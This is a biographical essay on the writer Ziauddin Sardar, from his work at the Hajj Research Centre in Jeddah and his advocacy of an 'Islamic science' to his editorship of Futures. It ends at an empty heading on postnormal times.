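# Ziauddin Sardar: a professional biography, from science writer to postnormal futurist

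## Early life, training and the Hajj Research Centre, to 1979

Ziauddin Sardar is a British writer of Pakistani birth who has worked as a science journalist, broadcaster, critic of Western and Muslim ideas about science, and futurist. His best-known idea is "postnormal times", his name for a transitional age in which old orthodoxies are failing and new ones have not yet formed. He has moved through a good many institutions, roughly in this order:

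| Date | Work |
| --- | --- |
| 1951 | Birth in Dipalpur, Pakistan |
| 1961 | Move to London |
| Early 1970s | Physics and information science at City University; Muslim student politics |
| 1975–1979 | Hajj Research Centre, Jeddah |
| From 1979 | Science reporting for *Nature*, then *New Scientist* |
| 1980s | Television; coordinator of the Ijmalis, a circle of Muslim intellectuals |
| Late 1980s and 1990s | Adviser to the Malaysian politician Anwar Ibrahim |
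| 1999–2012 | Editor of the journal *Futures* |
| 2010 | First essay on postnormal times |
| 2010s | Founder of the magazine *Critical Muslim* and of a centre for postnormal studies |
| 2025 | Director of a futures institute at the International Islamic University Malaysia |

Sardar's first job was research on the hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The word literally means setting out for a place (al-Ken, 1995, *The Hajj*). Muslims who have the health and wealth to make the journey have a duty to do so once in their lifetime (University of Leeds). Pilgrims circle the Kaaba, the cube-shaped shrine in Mecca's Sacred Mosque. On the ninth day of the last Islamic month they stand in prayer on the plain of Arafat, and after sunset they all leave to sleep at Muzdalifah. The next morning they go to Mina and throw pebbles at three pillars that represent the devil. Because the calendar fixes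 the days, all the pilgrims need the same few miles of road at the same hours.

Sardar also worked in science policy and futures studies throughout his career. Science policy is the study and practice of how governments fund, organise and direct research and technology. Futures studies is the academic field that examines possible, probable and preferred futures instead of predicting a single one.

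### Hackney and City University

Most of what is on record about Sardar's youth comes from Sardar. His longest account is in his interviews with Paul Merchant for the *Science and Religion* series of the British Library's Oral History of British Science, which the catalogue dates to October and November 2016. The outline of this account is more reliable than its details. Sardar told Merchant that his younger son complains, "dad, you embellish everything". He also described beating his physics teacher at chess in the 1960s with openings he had learned from Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov was born in 1963 and was at most six years old at the time.

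Sardar's father, an engineer at a biscuit factory in the Punjab, helped lead a strike there and left for Britain in 1958, shortly before Pakistan came under martial law. The family followed in 1961 and settled in Hackney, east London. British employers did not recognise the father's degree, and he went to work at Ford's plant in Dagenham. Sardar entered Brooke House, a local comprehensive school, in the bottom stream. By the sixth form he was taking A levels and winning London debating championships.

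Sardar pestered the *Hackney Gazette* until it gave him freelance writing work, and he edited the science pages of *Sixth Form Opinion*, a national magazine for school pupils. The chronology on his website also lists *Zenith*, "a monthly magazine by and for the Muslim youth in Britain", before his university years.

After covering a council meeting about pensioners for the *Gazette*, he took a leaflet from a Malaysian student on the way out, and through him joined the Federation of Student Islamic Societies (FOSIS), the national network of Muslim student groups. He started a branch at his school and later became the federation's general secretary, touring universities to persuade Muslim students to form societies and affiliate. He also presided for some years over the London Islamic Circle, which met on Saturdays at the site of the Central London Mosque. Most members were postgraduates, many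 in the sciences, and by his account they argued less about theology than about how Muslim societies had lost their science and philosophy and how to get them back. A smaller study group read classical Islamic texts with a Sudanese philosopher, Jafar Sheikh Idris.

Sardar read applied physics at City University because his parents could afford only the bus fare and City was one bus ride away. He took a lower second, which he blamed largely on the quantum mechanics paper. The author who influenced him most in those years was al-Biruni, the eleventh-century scholar who measured specific gravities and also wrote a study of Indian society. Sardar took from him the rule that each kind of inquiry has its own methods, so the same methods cannot settle both physical and metaphysical questions. But he came to think that values belong inside science.

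Sardar stayed at City for a master's degree in information science, which he remembered as "glorified library science plus automation and computing". He wrote his thesis on the readability of scientific journals and found the work easy after physics. During the degree he met the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, who sat down beside him in the university refectory. Ravetz was running the Council for Science and Society, which set up working groups on the social effects of research, and he hired Sardar to supply material to one of them. Ravetz also gave him a systematic course of reading in the history and philosophy of science. He later persuaded a sceptical group of editors to let Sardar write the chapter on science policy in developing countries for a large reference volume. The fee helped pay for the travel for Sardar's first book.

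### How he came to Jeddah

Sardar was living on the seventeenth floor of a Hackney tower block when two strangers knocked on his door. One was a German convert to Islam. The other was Sami Angawi, a young Saudi architect who was born in Mecca and had trained in Texas, according to Peterson's *Angawi, Sami (1948–)*. They had heard of Sardar through Saudi members of FOSIS. They told him that developers were demolishing old Mecca and that traffic was choking the hajj, and they offered him a very good salary to come and work on both problems. Sardar admitted to Merchant that until then he had not known the hajj had problems.

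Angawi founded the Hajj Research Centre for reasons that went beyond traffic. In *Establishing the Sacred Balance*, he describes a discipline he named "Hajjiology", the study of the whole journey to the holy places by every available science. Its guiding idea is *al-Mizan*, the Qur'anic term for balance, which he applies to tradition and modernity, openness and privacy, and stability and movement. He sees Mecca as a sanctuary in a barren valley, never meant to be a city, so he thinks a planner should begin with the Kaaba, the pilgrims and the terrain.

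Accounts differ on whether Sardar started in Jeddah in 1974 or 1975, but 1975 is right. He dated the recruiting visit to "late '74, early '75" and said that he was in Jeddah within a few months, so 1974 was at most the year of the invitation. *The Information Unit of the Hajj Research Centre* (Sardar, 1978), written while he was still on the staff, dates the centre to 1975, as do Angawi and Peterson. Umm Al-Qura University likewise traces its present hajj institute to a research unit founded at King Abdul Aziz University, Jeddah, in the Islamic year 1395, which began in January 1975.

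Sardar's *Mecca: The Sacred City* (2014) is a prize-winning history of the city that includes accounts of his own pilgrimages. In an extract published in The Independent as *Journey to Mecca*, he dates a scene from his first hajj to 16 December 1975. Buses are gridlocked between Muzdalifah and Mina, and an old man leads him away from the road, lies down on a sheet and dies. Pilgrims make that crossing on the tenth day of the hajj month, which fell on about 13 December that year, so his date is about three days late, but the season and year are right.

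### The information unit and the centre's research

The Hajj Research Centre employed architects, a transport engineer, a zoologist and health specialists. The university appointed people only in disciplines for which they held a certificate. Sardar's degree was in information science, so he became "Information Consultant".

In 1978 Sardar described his unit in *Aslib Proceedings*, a British journal for information specialists, and defined the centre's task as studying the environment of the hajj. This broad task required the unit to work with engineers, hydrologists and historians at once, and Sardar recalled acting as a go-between. He found the data and methods each team needed, brought in outside specialists, and helped combine the teams' separate studies.

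Al-Ken, who used the centre's reports for his doctorate, is the best independent guide to what it gathered. The reports start with the hajj season of 1973, two years before the centre was founded, and cover the number of cars, the layout of camps, the services of the licensed pilgrim guides, the animals slaughtered and the movement of crowds. Others dealt with the stoning area at Mina, groundwater around the Sacred Mosque, and pilgrims' incomes, schooling and backgrounds. Al-Ken also cites a 1981 study by its number in the centre's data bank, so a catalogued collection existed within two years of Sardar's departure. It is not clear how much of it his unit had built. The centre reached a wider public with its *Hajj studies* (1978), published in London by Croom Helm. The volume also appears in lists of Sardar's own books, sometimes under 1979.

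The centre's most ambitious product was a computer simulation of the hajj and the city. Sardar said that the team borrowed the approach of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on population and resources by Donella Meadows and colleagues. This kind of model tracks quantities that accumulate, such as pilgrims in a valley or buses on a road, the rates at which they rise and fall, and how they affect one another. Modellers can change one number and run the model forward to see what happens to the rest. About twelve people collected data for the simulation. They measured exhaust fumes, looked for fire-resistant tents, photographed the crowds from the air and in time lapse, and worked out how many people could circle the Kaaba before they began to crush one another.

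Sardar told Merchant that this limit was 78,000 people and that the exhaust came to 78 tons a day. The repeated digits may be a coincidence. In *How Mecca became a death trap* (New Statesman, 1999), he had put the fumes at some 80 tons a day at the peak of the hajj. Seif EL-Nasr (2025), in *The Lost Mecca*, a summary of the memoir, also gives 80 tons, but for Mina alone.

The work produced two arguments. The first was that new roads did not relieve congestion, because extra lanes drew in extra vehicles. Transport planners call this induced demand. Sardar credited the idea to a transport engineer named Jevons, writing in 1956, though the Jevons known for a similar paradox was a Victorian economist who wrote about coal. The second argument was that walking spread out arrivals. Buses deliver thousands of people to a ritual site at the same moment, while walkers set their own pace and arrive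 over a period of hours, which lowers the peak load on any gate, ramp or bridge even though the total number of pilgrims is the same. The centre therefore wanted shaded walkways and trees, cars only in certain areas, and no tunnels. It also drew up an alternative to the official plan for the city.

### The rebuilding of Mecca

Sardar said that Saudi princes and ministers came to see the model every couple of weeks and seemed convinced when they left, but nothing came of the visits. He blamed corruption, a taste for "ultra-modernity" and the queue of foreign contractors, whom the staff nicknamed either "Mr Proposal" or "Mr Invoice". Many of the engineers designing the works were not Muslims and so could not legally visit the sites.

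Sardar wrote in the New Statesman that builders instead constructed multi-lane roads and flyovers, tunnels between the Sacred Mosque and Mina, and a two-level platform at the stoning pillars, from which people fell or were pushed. They flattened hills and bulldozed most of the old quarters. Much of the largest construction came after his time at the Centre: EL-Nasr dates one expansion of the mosque to 1988–2005. *Mecca*, a review of Sardar's book by Wazir (2014), describes worshippers filing out of the mosque into the shopping mall of the neighbouring five-star complex, the Abraj al-Bait.

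The deadliest of the crushes between 1990 and 2006 that EL-Nasr lists from the memoir happened in a tunnel in 1990. Sardar wrote in 1999 that several hundred people died, but that figure is too low. The summary of his memoir gives 1,426, and al-Ken, writing five years after the event with support from the Saudi information ministry, gives more than 1,400.

It is harder to establish whether the centre foresaw the 1990 crush. Sardar called the tunnels "death traps" in 1999. EL-Nasr, following the memoir, writes that the centre itself used those words before the tunnels were built, and Sardar repeated in 2016 that it had opposed them. All of this is testimony given after the crush by a member of the losing side. It is plausible, since a tunnel is exactly the kind of bottleneck that would be dangerous according to the argument about timing, but a dated report from the 1970s would be stronger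 evidence. EL-Nasr also reports that Sardar predicted a major tragedy every three years. The seven crushes that EL-Nasr lists between 1990 and 2006 came on average a little under three years apart, so the predicted rate is about right, but it is uncertain when Sardar made the prediction.

The Saudi authorities did not entirely ignore the case for walking. Sardar says in his memoir that Mecca changed "almost never" in line with the centre's advice, but in 1999 he reported that new pedestrian ways between Mina and Arafat were a great success and that the government had banned private vehicles from the hajj area the year before. In the same article he called the centre "now defunct", but it had moved to Umm Al-Qura University and was still producing research in the 1990s. Angawi, who directed the centre for fourteen years, is much milder in his criticism than Sardar. He has mixed feelings about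 skyscrapers around the Kaaba and wants a full review of the city's development, but he credits the authorities with doing what they can for a growing number of pilgrims.

### The walk with a donkey

Sardar tested the argument for making the pilgrimage on foot by walking from Jeddah to Mecca with a donkey. He has told the story in at least two ways. In the comic 1999 version, he follows the last leg of the old caravan route from Yemen for three days. Bedouin who think he is mad try to have him arrested, and the donkey runs off with his provisions, chasing another male. He catches it, leaves it in the grounds of the Mecca Intercontinental and carries his own bags. He presents the walk as proof that going on foot is the easiest, safest and most satisfying way to make the pilgrimage.

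The memoir, in EL-Nasr's summary, is longer and more rueful. In this version Sardar travels with a friend called Zafar, a guide called Ali and a donkey called Genghis, which cost him 5,000 riyals after a two-week search. Genghis proves a burden, so they tie him up by an old well and Ali arranges for a truck to take the donkey to Mina. Sardar walks on along the motorway, frightened by the traffic. At Mina he feels pleased with himself until he meets a man who has spent seven years walking from Somalia. He does not feel the spiritual lift he had hoped for. His experience does little to recommend walking, at least along a Saudi highway, and is hard to reconcile with the proof he claimed in 1999.

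The year of the walk is also uncertain. The chronology on Sardar's website lists it before his 1977 publications. According to EL-Nasr, it was his fifth hajj. If his first was in December 1975 and he went every year, the fifth would have fallen at the end of October 1979. Sardar told Merchant that he left the centre in 1979, after about four years, and went straight to Iran to report for *Nature*. Either he returned for a last pilgrimage or the "five years" in the memoir is a round number. The chronology's earlier date fits the rest of his movements better.

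By then he had concluded that good research was useless to a government that did not want it. Saudi officials planned for the next year's crowd, and he kept asking why they did not plan ten or fifteen years ahead. This question interested him in studying the future. His office hours ended at two, and he wrote most of *The Future of Muslim Civilisation* (1979) in the afternoons at the university library, which would buy any book he asked for. He brought his savings home as £44,000 in cash in a carrier bag, and bought a house in Colindale, north London, to be near the British Library's newspaper collection, where he could search the Middle Eastern press for science stories.

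## Reporting on science in Muslim countries and the case for an Islamic science

Sardar left Jeddah complaining that a rich government bought roads from foreign firms and ignored its own researchers. He had already made a more general version of that complaint in his first book, *Science, Technology and Development in the Muslim World* (1977), where he argued that Muslim countries depended heavily on the West and that Western ideas of development and technology did not suit them. He wanted them to move beyond their colonial inheritance and develop their own approach.

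Sardar began the book with a definition of the Muslim world and a chapter on a Muslim view of science, then turned to science policy, the cultural and social sides of development, aid and trade, and the choice between agriculture and industry. This order fits the thesis, because a government that takes its picture of a developed country from abroad will also import its machines, and then its engineers and spare parts. On this reasoning, aid that pays for the machines does nothing to end the dependence.

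Library catalogues list the Muslim Institute in London, which Sardar had worked to establish, as the book's corporate author, so he was writing partly on its behalf. Sagafi-nejad (1979), of the University of Washington, reviewed the book for American specialists on the Middle East, and Routledge put it back into print in 2016.

### *Nature* and *New Scientist*

Sardar writes on his website that he was Muslim World correspondent for *Nature* and then Middle East science consultant for *New Scientist*. He began working for *Nature* in 1979 with a trip to revolutionary Iran. He had probably moved to *New Scientist* by 23 October 1980, when it published his article "Can science come back to Islam?"

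Sardar recalled that article twenty-one years later in an essay for IslamOnline, a Muslim website. In 1980 the oil producers' cartel OPEC was at the height of its power, Iran had just had its revolution, and many Muslim academics thought a cultural revival was under way. He said he was only putting into words what scientists were already asking him. He complained that histories of science left out Muslim achievements, and asked what had motivated people like al-Biruni and Ibn al-Haytham, the eleventh-century pioneer of optics. He also asked how Muslim societies could now encourage the same values and direct research to their own needs.

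Sardar says the article "kicked off a global debate", and his critics did take him seriously. The best known of them, the Pakistani nuclear physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy, devoted a section of *Islam and Science* (1991) to him. It focused mainly on a second *New Scientist* article, "Why Islam needs Islamic science", from April 1982, in which Sardar declared that the quest for an Islamic science was the most urgent task facing Muslims. Hoodbhoy objected that this placed it above poor schooling, widespread ignorance of basic science and total dependence on Western technology.

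In a later essay for the New Statesman, Sardar wrote that most Muslim states gave research a very low priority, that the little they did usually served defence, and that no Muslim country had a university of international renown. He endorsed the United Nations' Arab Human Development Report of 2003, which blamed authoritarian thinking, universities without autonomy, poor libraries and laboratories, and lack of money. He told Garner in an interview for *Times Higher Education* that most Muslims think science "is something you can buy". A country can buy and run a power station without anyone there having learned to design one.

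There was little dispute that science in the Islamic world was in poor condition. Abdus Salam, the Pakistani physicist who shared the Nobel Prize in 1979, called its state "abysmal" in his foreword to Hoodbhoy's book. The disagreement was over whether efforts to improve it should be Islamic in any way.

### Sardar's argument

In the IslamOnline essay, Sardar defined Islamic science as systematic observation and experiment that lead to models and theories and generate "universal knowledge". He did not mean a separate physics for believers. An atheist could do Islamic science in this sense, and its experiments could fail. One of Sardar's exemplars was al-Razi, a physician who died in 925 and whose clinical observations of smallpox any doctor could use.

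Sardar's case starts with how countries choose what to research. None can investigate everything, so somebody decides which questions scientists will ask and which of them the state will fund. Those decisions express values, even if nobody admits it. A poor country that copies a rich country's research agenda therefore adopts that country's priorities, usually without discussing them.

Since values shape science anyway, Sardar wanted societies to state them openly and argue about them. He thought Islam could supply the terms for that argument in a Muslim society. A study in the early 1980s, sponsored by the International Federation of Institutes of Advanced Study in Stockholm, proposed ten concepts as a framework. Four stand alone: *tawheed* (unity), *khilafa* (trusteeship), *ibadah* (worship) and *ilm* (knowledge). The other six form opposing pairs: *halal* and *haram* (lawful and unlawful),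 *adl* and *zulm* (justice and injustice), and *istislah* and *dhiya* (public interest and waste). In this framework, research within these limits is a form of worship.

Three of the ten concepts matter most for setting priorities. *Khilafa* is the idea that human beings hold nature in trust, so damage to it counts as harm even if nobody owns what was damaged. *Istislah* concerns the benefit of the public as a whole, and *adl* concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed among its members.

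As one example of how priorities might change, Sardar wrote that the right kind of science would have tackled bilharzia in Egypt and the Sudan instead of following an agenda copied from abroad. Bilharzia is caused by parasitic worms that spend part of their lives in freshwater snails and enter people through the skin, so it spreads among those who wade in ponds and irrigation canals.

Suppose a research council can afford one new laboratory and must choose between bilharzia and a field that is fashionable overseas. If it ranks proposals by which foreign journals might publish them, the fashionable field will probably win. *Istislah* requires the council to ask how many people each laboratory would help, and *adl* requires it to ask who they are. Many of the people bilharzia research would help are farm workers and children whose families cannot easily pay for treatment. *Khilafa* affects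 the design of the programme too, because a chemical that kills the snails may also kill fish. The council might therefore fund research on canals and clean water as well as on drugs. It could not declare a drug effective on religious grounds, and drug trials would run as they would anywhere else.

Sardar also wanted research on diarrhoea and dysentery in Pakistan, flood control in Bangladesh, and the problems of refugees. He said that almost three-quarters of the world's political refugees were Muslim, and wanted research centres to develop quick, clean temporary housing and cheap ways of supplying water in an emergency. He also wanted scientists to study what Muslim societies already knew. His favourite example was the *qanat*, a system of wells and tunnels that carries groundwater to villages. He considered it superior to modern irrigation schemes but offered no measurements to support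 the comparison.

A secular health ministry could make bilharzia its top priority without using Islamic concepts. The best argument in Sardar's writing for using them is political. He held that an Islamic science worthy of the name "must involve the citizens", and a Muslim public already knows these concepts and could hold a ministry to them. He said that Pakistan had begun to have this kind of debate in the 1980s, and that officials suppressed it once they saw that it might move money away from nuclear research. He cited no document for this. Hoodbhoy remembered General Zia's military government paying for conferences on how to Islamise science during the same years. Both accounts could be true if the government welcomed discussion of Islam and physics but not of its budget.

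Sardar sometimes went beyond arguing about priorities. He asked what would happen to science if Islamic assumptions about nature, time, logic and humanity replaced the present ones, and what basic method biologists would use instead of vivisection. Hoodbhoy reports that in the 1982 article Sardar found Western science unsuitable because of its epistemology (its account of how we know things) as well as its harmful applications. This is a much bigger claim, and the bilharzia example does not support it, because everything in that example happens before and around the experiment. Much of the hostility to Sardar came from readers who thought the bigger claim was his real one.

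### Allies and rivals among believers

From the early 1980s Sardar coordinated a circle of Muslim intellectuals who called themselves the Ijmalis, "those who value Beauty". The *Journal of Islamic Science*, published from 1985 by a new centre in Aligarh, India, provided a regular outlet for the arguments over Islamic science, and its contributors debated and criticised the ten concepts. Conferences followed in Riyadh, Islamabad, Kuala Lumpur and Rabat.

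Sardar spent much of his energy disagreeing with other Muslims who wanted to bring religion and knowledge together. One was Ismail al-Faruqi, whose programme for the "Islamization of Knowledge" aimed to establish Islam's relevance to each modern discipline. Sardar thought this had the order backwards, because it left the disciplines as they were and made Islam fit them. Hoodbhoy quotes his view that "it is modern knowledge which needs to be made relevant to Islam". Zaidi, reviewing a collection of Sardar's essays from 2003, wrote that followers of al-Faruqi's project probably knew Sardar best for his attack on it.

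Maurice Bucaille, a French surgeon, had a far larger readership. In *The Bible, the Qur'an and Science* he took verses about embryos, bees or the heavens, chose a possible meaning that matched a modern finding, and concluded that the Qur'an had anticipated science. Muslim organisations gave away hundreds of thousands of copies. Hoodbhoy's objections are hard to answer. Someone already certain that the text cannot be wrong is not testing it, and a verse read as predicting an expanding universe will need a new interpretation if astronomers find the universe contracting. Bucaille's book also contains no prediction of a physical fact that was still unknown.

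Sardar, like Hoodbhoy, opposed the search for relativity and quantum mechanics in scripture. He compared it to creationism and called it a "highly toxic combination" of fundamentalism and science. He singled out a mid-1990s programme in Pakistan to harness the energy of jinn, the spirits mentioned in the Qur'an.

Seyyed Hossein Nasr, an Iranian philosopher who had studied physics at MIT and taken a doctorate in history at Harvard, was a more formidable opponent. He saw the study of nature as a way to appreciate God's creation and, through it, to know God. He rejected the modern view that Islam and science do not conflict. He argued that *ilm* means knowledge of God, and that a science based on reason and observation alone will erode faith even when devout people practise it. A truly Islamic science, he held, would derive from the divine intellect, and "the seat of intellect is the heart rather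 than the head".

Sardar objected that Nasr's position leaves nothing for a scientist to do. If all inquiry is subordinate to mystical experience, it has no place for conjecture and hypothesis and cannot answer the practical questions of a clinic or an irrigation board. He also accused Nasr of distorting history by dwelling on alchemy, astrology and the occult at the expense of the exact sciences, and cited historians such as David King and Donald Hill in support. His criticism had been milder in *Islamic Futures* (1985), where he said only that Nasr overemphasised metaphysics and neglected the quantitative side, and Hoodbhoy read him as broadly an admirer. By the time of the IslamOnline essay, Sardar was calling Nasr's position "mystical fundamentalism".

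### Salam and Hoodbhoy

Salam objected to the term "Islamic science". In the foreword he wrote that there was "only one universal science", and no more an Islamic science than a Hindu, Jewish or Christian one. He thought Nasr and Sardar were doing "a great disservice" to science in Muslim countries if they were calling for a science with religious and not cultural motives. He proposed training many scientists, including enough basic researchers to teach the rest, keeping up contact with colleagues abroad, and getting the Gulf states to pay for more of it.

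The strongest evidence on this side is Salam's own prize. He was a believer and Steven Weinberg an avowed atheist, yet they arrived at the same theory unifying the electromagnetic and weak nuclear forces while working far apart. That is very good evidence that the test of a theory does not depend on its author's faith, but it has no bearing on which research a government should fund. Salam also conceded in passing that any bias he might have towards unification was "unconsciously motivated by my background as a Muslim". Sardar could have cited this as a strong example of values influencing a scientist's choice of problem, although Weinberg chose the same problem without sharing Salam's faith.

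In his chapter on whether there can be an Islamic science, Hoodbhoy says flatly that there cannot. He knew of no machine, drug, experiment or testable fact that Islamic science had produced. Instead, he cited papers on the speed of heaven, the temperature of hell and the chemical composition of jinn. His mockery is fair to those papers but not to Sardar, who also despised them. To show that his own version works, Sardar would have to point to a research programme that it redirected, and he has not done so.

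Hoodbhoy also thought that much of the critique was secondhand. He accepted as "serious and valid criticisms" the claims that science is not free of values and that some of its products are destructive, but he said Marxists and anarchists had made them first, and named Marcuse, Kuhn, Ellul and Feyerabend. Sardar did owe a good deal to Western critics of science, having read his way into the subject under Ravetz. But borrowing their arguments did not make his unsound, and he added the list of Islamic concepts.

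Hoodbhoy found the list of concepts empty. "If the reader wants more than platitudes, he will be disappointed", he wrote. He also made fun of a flowchart in *The Future of Muslim Civilisation* that starts from a "Model of Medina State" and ends in a box marked "Muslim PAYOFF". He had a point, since almost any government would say it favoured justice and the public interest, and Sardar gave no rule for what to do when the two conflict.

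A more serious difficulty is who gets to interpret the concepts. Hoodbhoy noted that Muslims had never agreed on a definition of Islamic science, and that Iran had boycotted recent meetings on it. In a satire aimed at Nasr, he imagined chemists in two Muslim countries at war, each working on nerve gas with a clear conscience because a religious council had declared the other side infidels. The satire applies nearly as well to Sardar, because if *istislah* decides what scientists study, a general can claim that a bomb is in the public interest. Sardar's insistence on involving citizens is meant to prevent this, but it relies on a kind of democracy that Zia's Pakistan did not have.

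### What became of the idea

In the IslamOnline essay of about the start of 2002, Sardar wrote that the method he had argued for had lost ground in the early 1990s to the miracle-hunters and the mystics, and that universities from Kuala Lumpur to Islamabad were now teaching Nasr's version as Islamic science. "The Islamic science discourse now follows the way of the Taliban", he wrote. He saw real progress only in history. Historians had shown that Copernicus used theorems from the thirteenth-century observatory at Maragha, and Ekmeleddin Ihsanoglu's team in Istanbul had found that science remained active in the Ottoman Empire into the eighteenth century. Sardar thought a genuine revival was "rather remote".

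Ehsan Masood, a science journalist who edited a second collection of Sardar's essays, *How Do You Know?* (2006), concluded that these ideas had the least impact on Muslim readers. This agrees with Zaidi's remark that many of these readers knew Sardar as the critic of someone else's project.

Within a few years of the IslamOnline essay, Sardar was more hopeful and more willing to blame developments within Islam for the decline of science. In the New Statesman he wrote that religious scholars, jealous of the prestige of scientists and philosophers, had closed "the gates of *ijtihad*", or original thinking, around the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and so "buried scientific inquiry". Before a lecture at the Royal Society in December 2006, he told Garner that clerics had also narrowed the meaning of *ilm* to religious knowledge, and that of *ijma* from the consensus of a whole society to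 a consensus among themselves.

This is close to what Hoodbhoy and Salam had said in 1991, when they made religious orthodoxy a main cause of the decline. It is also hard to reconcile with some of Sardar's other statements. He opens the New Statesman essay by denying that Islam ever had a war between science and religion like the Christian one. His statement to Garner that science ceased to be part of Islamic culture after the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries also seems inconsistent with the later science that Ihsanoglu's team had been cataloguing. The historian Wael Hallaq had argued in 1984 that the gates of *ijtihad* never closed.

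Sardar had modest grounds for hope. He had visited al-Azhar University in Cairo for a Radio 4 documentary and found scientists who wanted science to have a place alongside theology. An adviser to the Organisation of the Islamic Conference's science commission told him that research could help reform Islamic thought, much as it had once transformed Muslim societies. These were statements of intent from people whose job was to promote science. Sardar told Garner to expect a struggle lasting several generations.

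### Magazines, television and newspapers

Sardar also worked as a journalist on subjects other than science. He lists a spell at London Weekend Television as a reporter and presenter on *Eastern Eye*, a Channel 4 programme, which cannot have begun before the channel went on air in November 1982. He then launched and edited *Inquiry*, a monthly "magazine of events and ideas", and presented *Encounters with Islam*, four half-hour programmes for BBC1. His later television work included *Battle for Islam*, a ninety-minute documentary for BBC2, and *Between the Mullahs and the Military*, a film about Pakistan for Channel 4's *Dispatches*. He wrote regularly for *The Independent*, occasionally for *The Times*, and as a columnist and special correspondent for the *New Statesman*, and he sat on a Friday panel on Sky News. *Why Do People Hate America?* (2002), written with his long-time co-author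 Merryl Wyn Davies, probably reached his widest readership. The profile *Ziauddin Sardar* calls it an international bestseller but gives no sales figures.

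## Futures studies: adviser, professor, editor and the idea of postnormal times

Sardar came to futures studies through the question he had put to Saudi officials, who planned only for the next year's pilgrims. In *The Future of Muslim Civilisation* (1979) he put the same question to Muslims in general. He took the Prophet's community at Medina as a model and tried to work out how to get from the present to a society with the same values. *Islamic Futures* followed in 1985, or 1986 in some lists.

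### Chicago and Kuala Lumpur

In the late 1980s Sardar ran the Centre for Policy and Futures Studies at East-West University, a small private institution in Chicago. Little about the centre's work is on record. Encyclopedia.pub, a reference site that reuses Wikipedia articles, treats the postnormal centre he set up in 2014 as a relaunch of the Chicago centre.

In 1987 he moved to Kuala Lumpur to advise Anwar Ibrahim, a former Muslim student leader who was then Malaysia's education minister and later became finance minister and deputy prime minister. It is hard to trace any Malaysian policy to Sardar's advice, and the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies omits the job from its biography of him. He returned to London in the late 1990s. Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad sacked Anwar in September 1998, and Anwar went to prison. In 2022, the year he became prime minister, Anwar wrote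 the afterword to Sardar's *Emerging Epistemologies*.

### The charge against futures studies

While working for Anwar, Sardar published his best-known attack on his own field. In *Colonising the future* (1993), he argued that futures studies was becoming a tool for Western control of other cultures, as he thought anthropology and development studies had been. His website lists the essay in the third issue of *Futures* for that year, but it more likely appeared in the second, because the catalogue record for Inayatullah's reply, *Colluding and colliding with the orientalists* (1993), lists the reply in that issue.

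Sardar had learned from his degree in information science how scholars come to be recognised as authorities in a new field. They build their reputations by being cited. Writers who are regularly cited together come to define the subject, and editors of bibliographies and textbooks pass their names on to students, who cite them in turn. This process can exclude other writers even if nobody intends it to.

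Sardar supported the argument with counts. The first issue of *Unesco Future Scan*, from June 1992, had four bibliographies and a single entry by a non-Western writer. A textbook by Edward Cornish, president of the World Future Society in Washington, listed 119 works, none by a non-Western author. For *What Futurists Believe* (1989), Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt showed a list of 125 futurists to ten corporate subscribers and ended up with seventeen white men, mostly American, with an average age of 58. They explained that non-Western futurists were less well known to American ones.

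He also criticised futurists who admired other cultures. He called the search for new markets and territory "the Columbus affliction". The "More syndrome", named after Thomas More, who wrote *Utopia*, was the habit of idealising non-Western thought and using it to repair the West. His main example was the physicist Fritjof Capra, who found modern physics in Indian metaphysics. Following the Indian writer Claude Alvares, Sardar objected that this reduces mysticism to whatever physicists currently believe, so it will look foolish when they change their minds. Hoodbhoy objected to Bucaille's reading of the Qur'an on much the same grounds.

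The counts are good evidence that the standard reference works left out most of the world, but much weaker evidence that the omission was deliberate. Sardar wrote that the whole point of technological forecasting was to maintain Western domination, but a bibliography of English-language books compiled in the United States would lean towards Americans even if its editor had no such aim. Sardar also did not mention the World Futures Studies Federation, which had been bringing together futurists from many countries since 1973.

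Sardar also criticised Malaysia's Vision 2020, claiming that its priorities came from *Global 2000*, an American government report, and not from Malaysians. His only evidence was a reference to that report. Vision 2020 was the flagship plan of the government in which Anwar was finance minister, so Sardar was either unusually independent for an adviser or had little influence.

The essay is still discussed, and Kulinich, a scholar at Seoul National University, describes its conclusion as an "ominous prediction". Sardar extended the argument in *Rescuing All Our Futures*, a collection he edited in the late 1990s, whose contributors complained of too much focus on forecasting and technology. He eventually co-wrote a textbook, which The Jakarta Post's *Why the world must take futures studies seriously* (2026) recommends as an alternative to a field in which elites interpret the future for everyone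 else.

### The professorships

Biographical notes often describe Sardar as a former professor at two London universities. The posts were these:

| Dates | University | Title | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1990s | Middlesex | Professor of Science Studies | Visiting |
| From 1999 | City | Professor of Postcolonial Studies | Visiting |
| 2001–2013 | Middlesex | Professor of Law and Society | Unclear, possibly part-time |

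The last of these is doubtful because the biographical notes do not say whether it was a full-time job. *The Ambiguous Intellectual*, Masood's introduction to the 2006 collection of Sardar's essays, opens by listing eight occupations, from writer to futurist. Professor is not among them, although Sardar had supposedly held the law chair for five years by then. In the 2010 journal version of *Welcome to postnormal times*, Sardar gave a private address in north-west London and a personal email account where academics normally name their department. But Middlesex lists the paper in its research repository, so the university did regard him as one of its own.

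### Editing *Futures*

In 1999 Sardar became editor of *Futures*, the journal that had printed his attack on the field, and he served for about thirteen years. The best evidence for when he left is an editorial dated August 2012 and printed that December. Fuller and Sardar's *Moving forward with complexity and diversity* (2012) announced that Ted Fuller of the University of Lincoln was becoming editor-in-chief and Sardar consulting editor. Sardar's centre says he left in 2013, and he has written of a fifteen-year editorship.

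Some of what he published addressed his own complaint. In 2003 the journal carried Milojevic and Inayatullah's *Futures dreaming outside and on the margins of the western world*, in which they argued that Western science fiction treats one culture's idea of time as universal. KB, the Dutch national library, lists papers in a 2010 issue on clashes between civilisations, on China and the United States, and on how farmers think about pesticides. For the journal's fortieth anniversary in 2008, Sardar commissioned a special issue on what the field had learned. The journal's founders had called their first editorial "Confidence from chaos" and expected better methods to make the future easier to control. Fuller and Sardar wrote in 2012 that futurists had since learned that this expectation was mistaken.

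It is hard to say how much of this was Sardar's doing. The journal was already publishing dissent in 1993, including his essay and the paper on science policy from which he later took the word "postnormal". Counting its authors by country before and after 1999, as he did with other people's bibliographies, would be a better test than a handful of titles.

### From post-normal science to postnormal times

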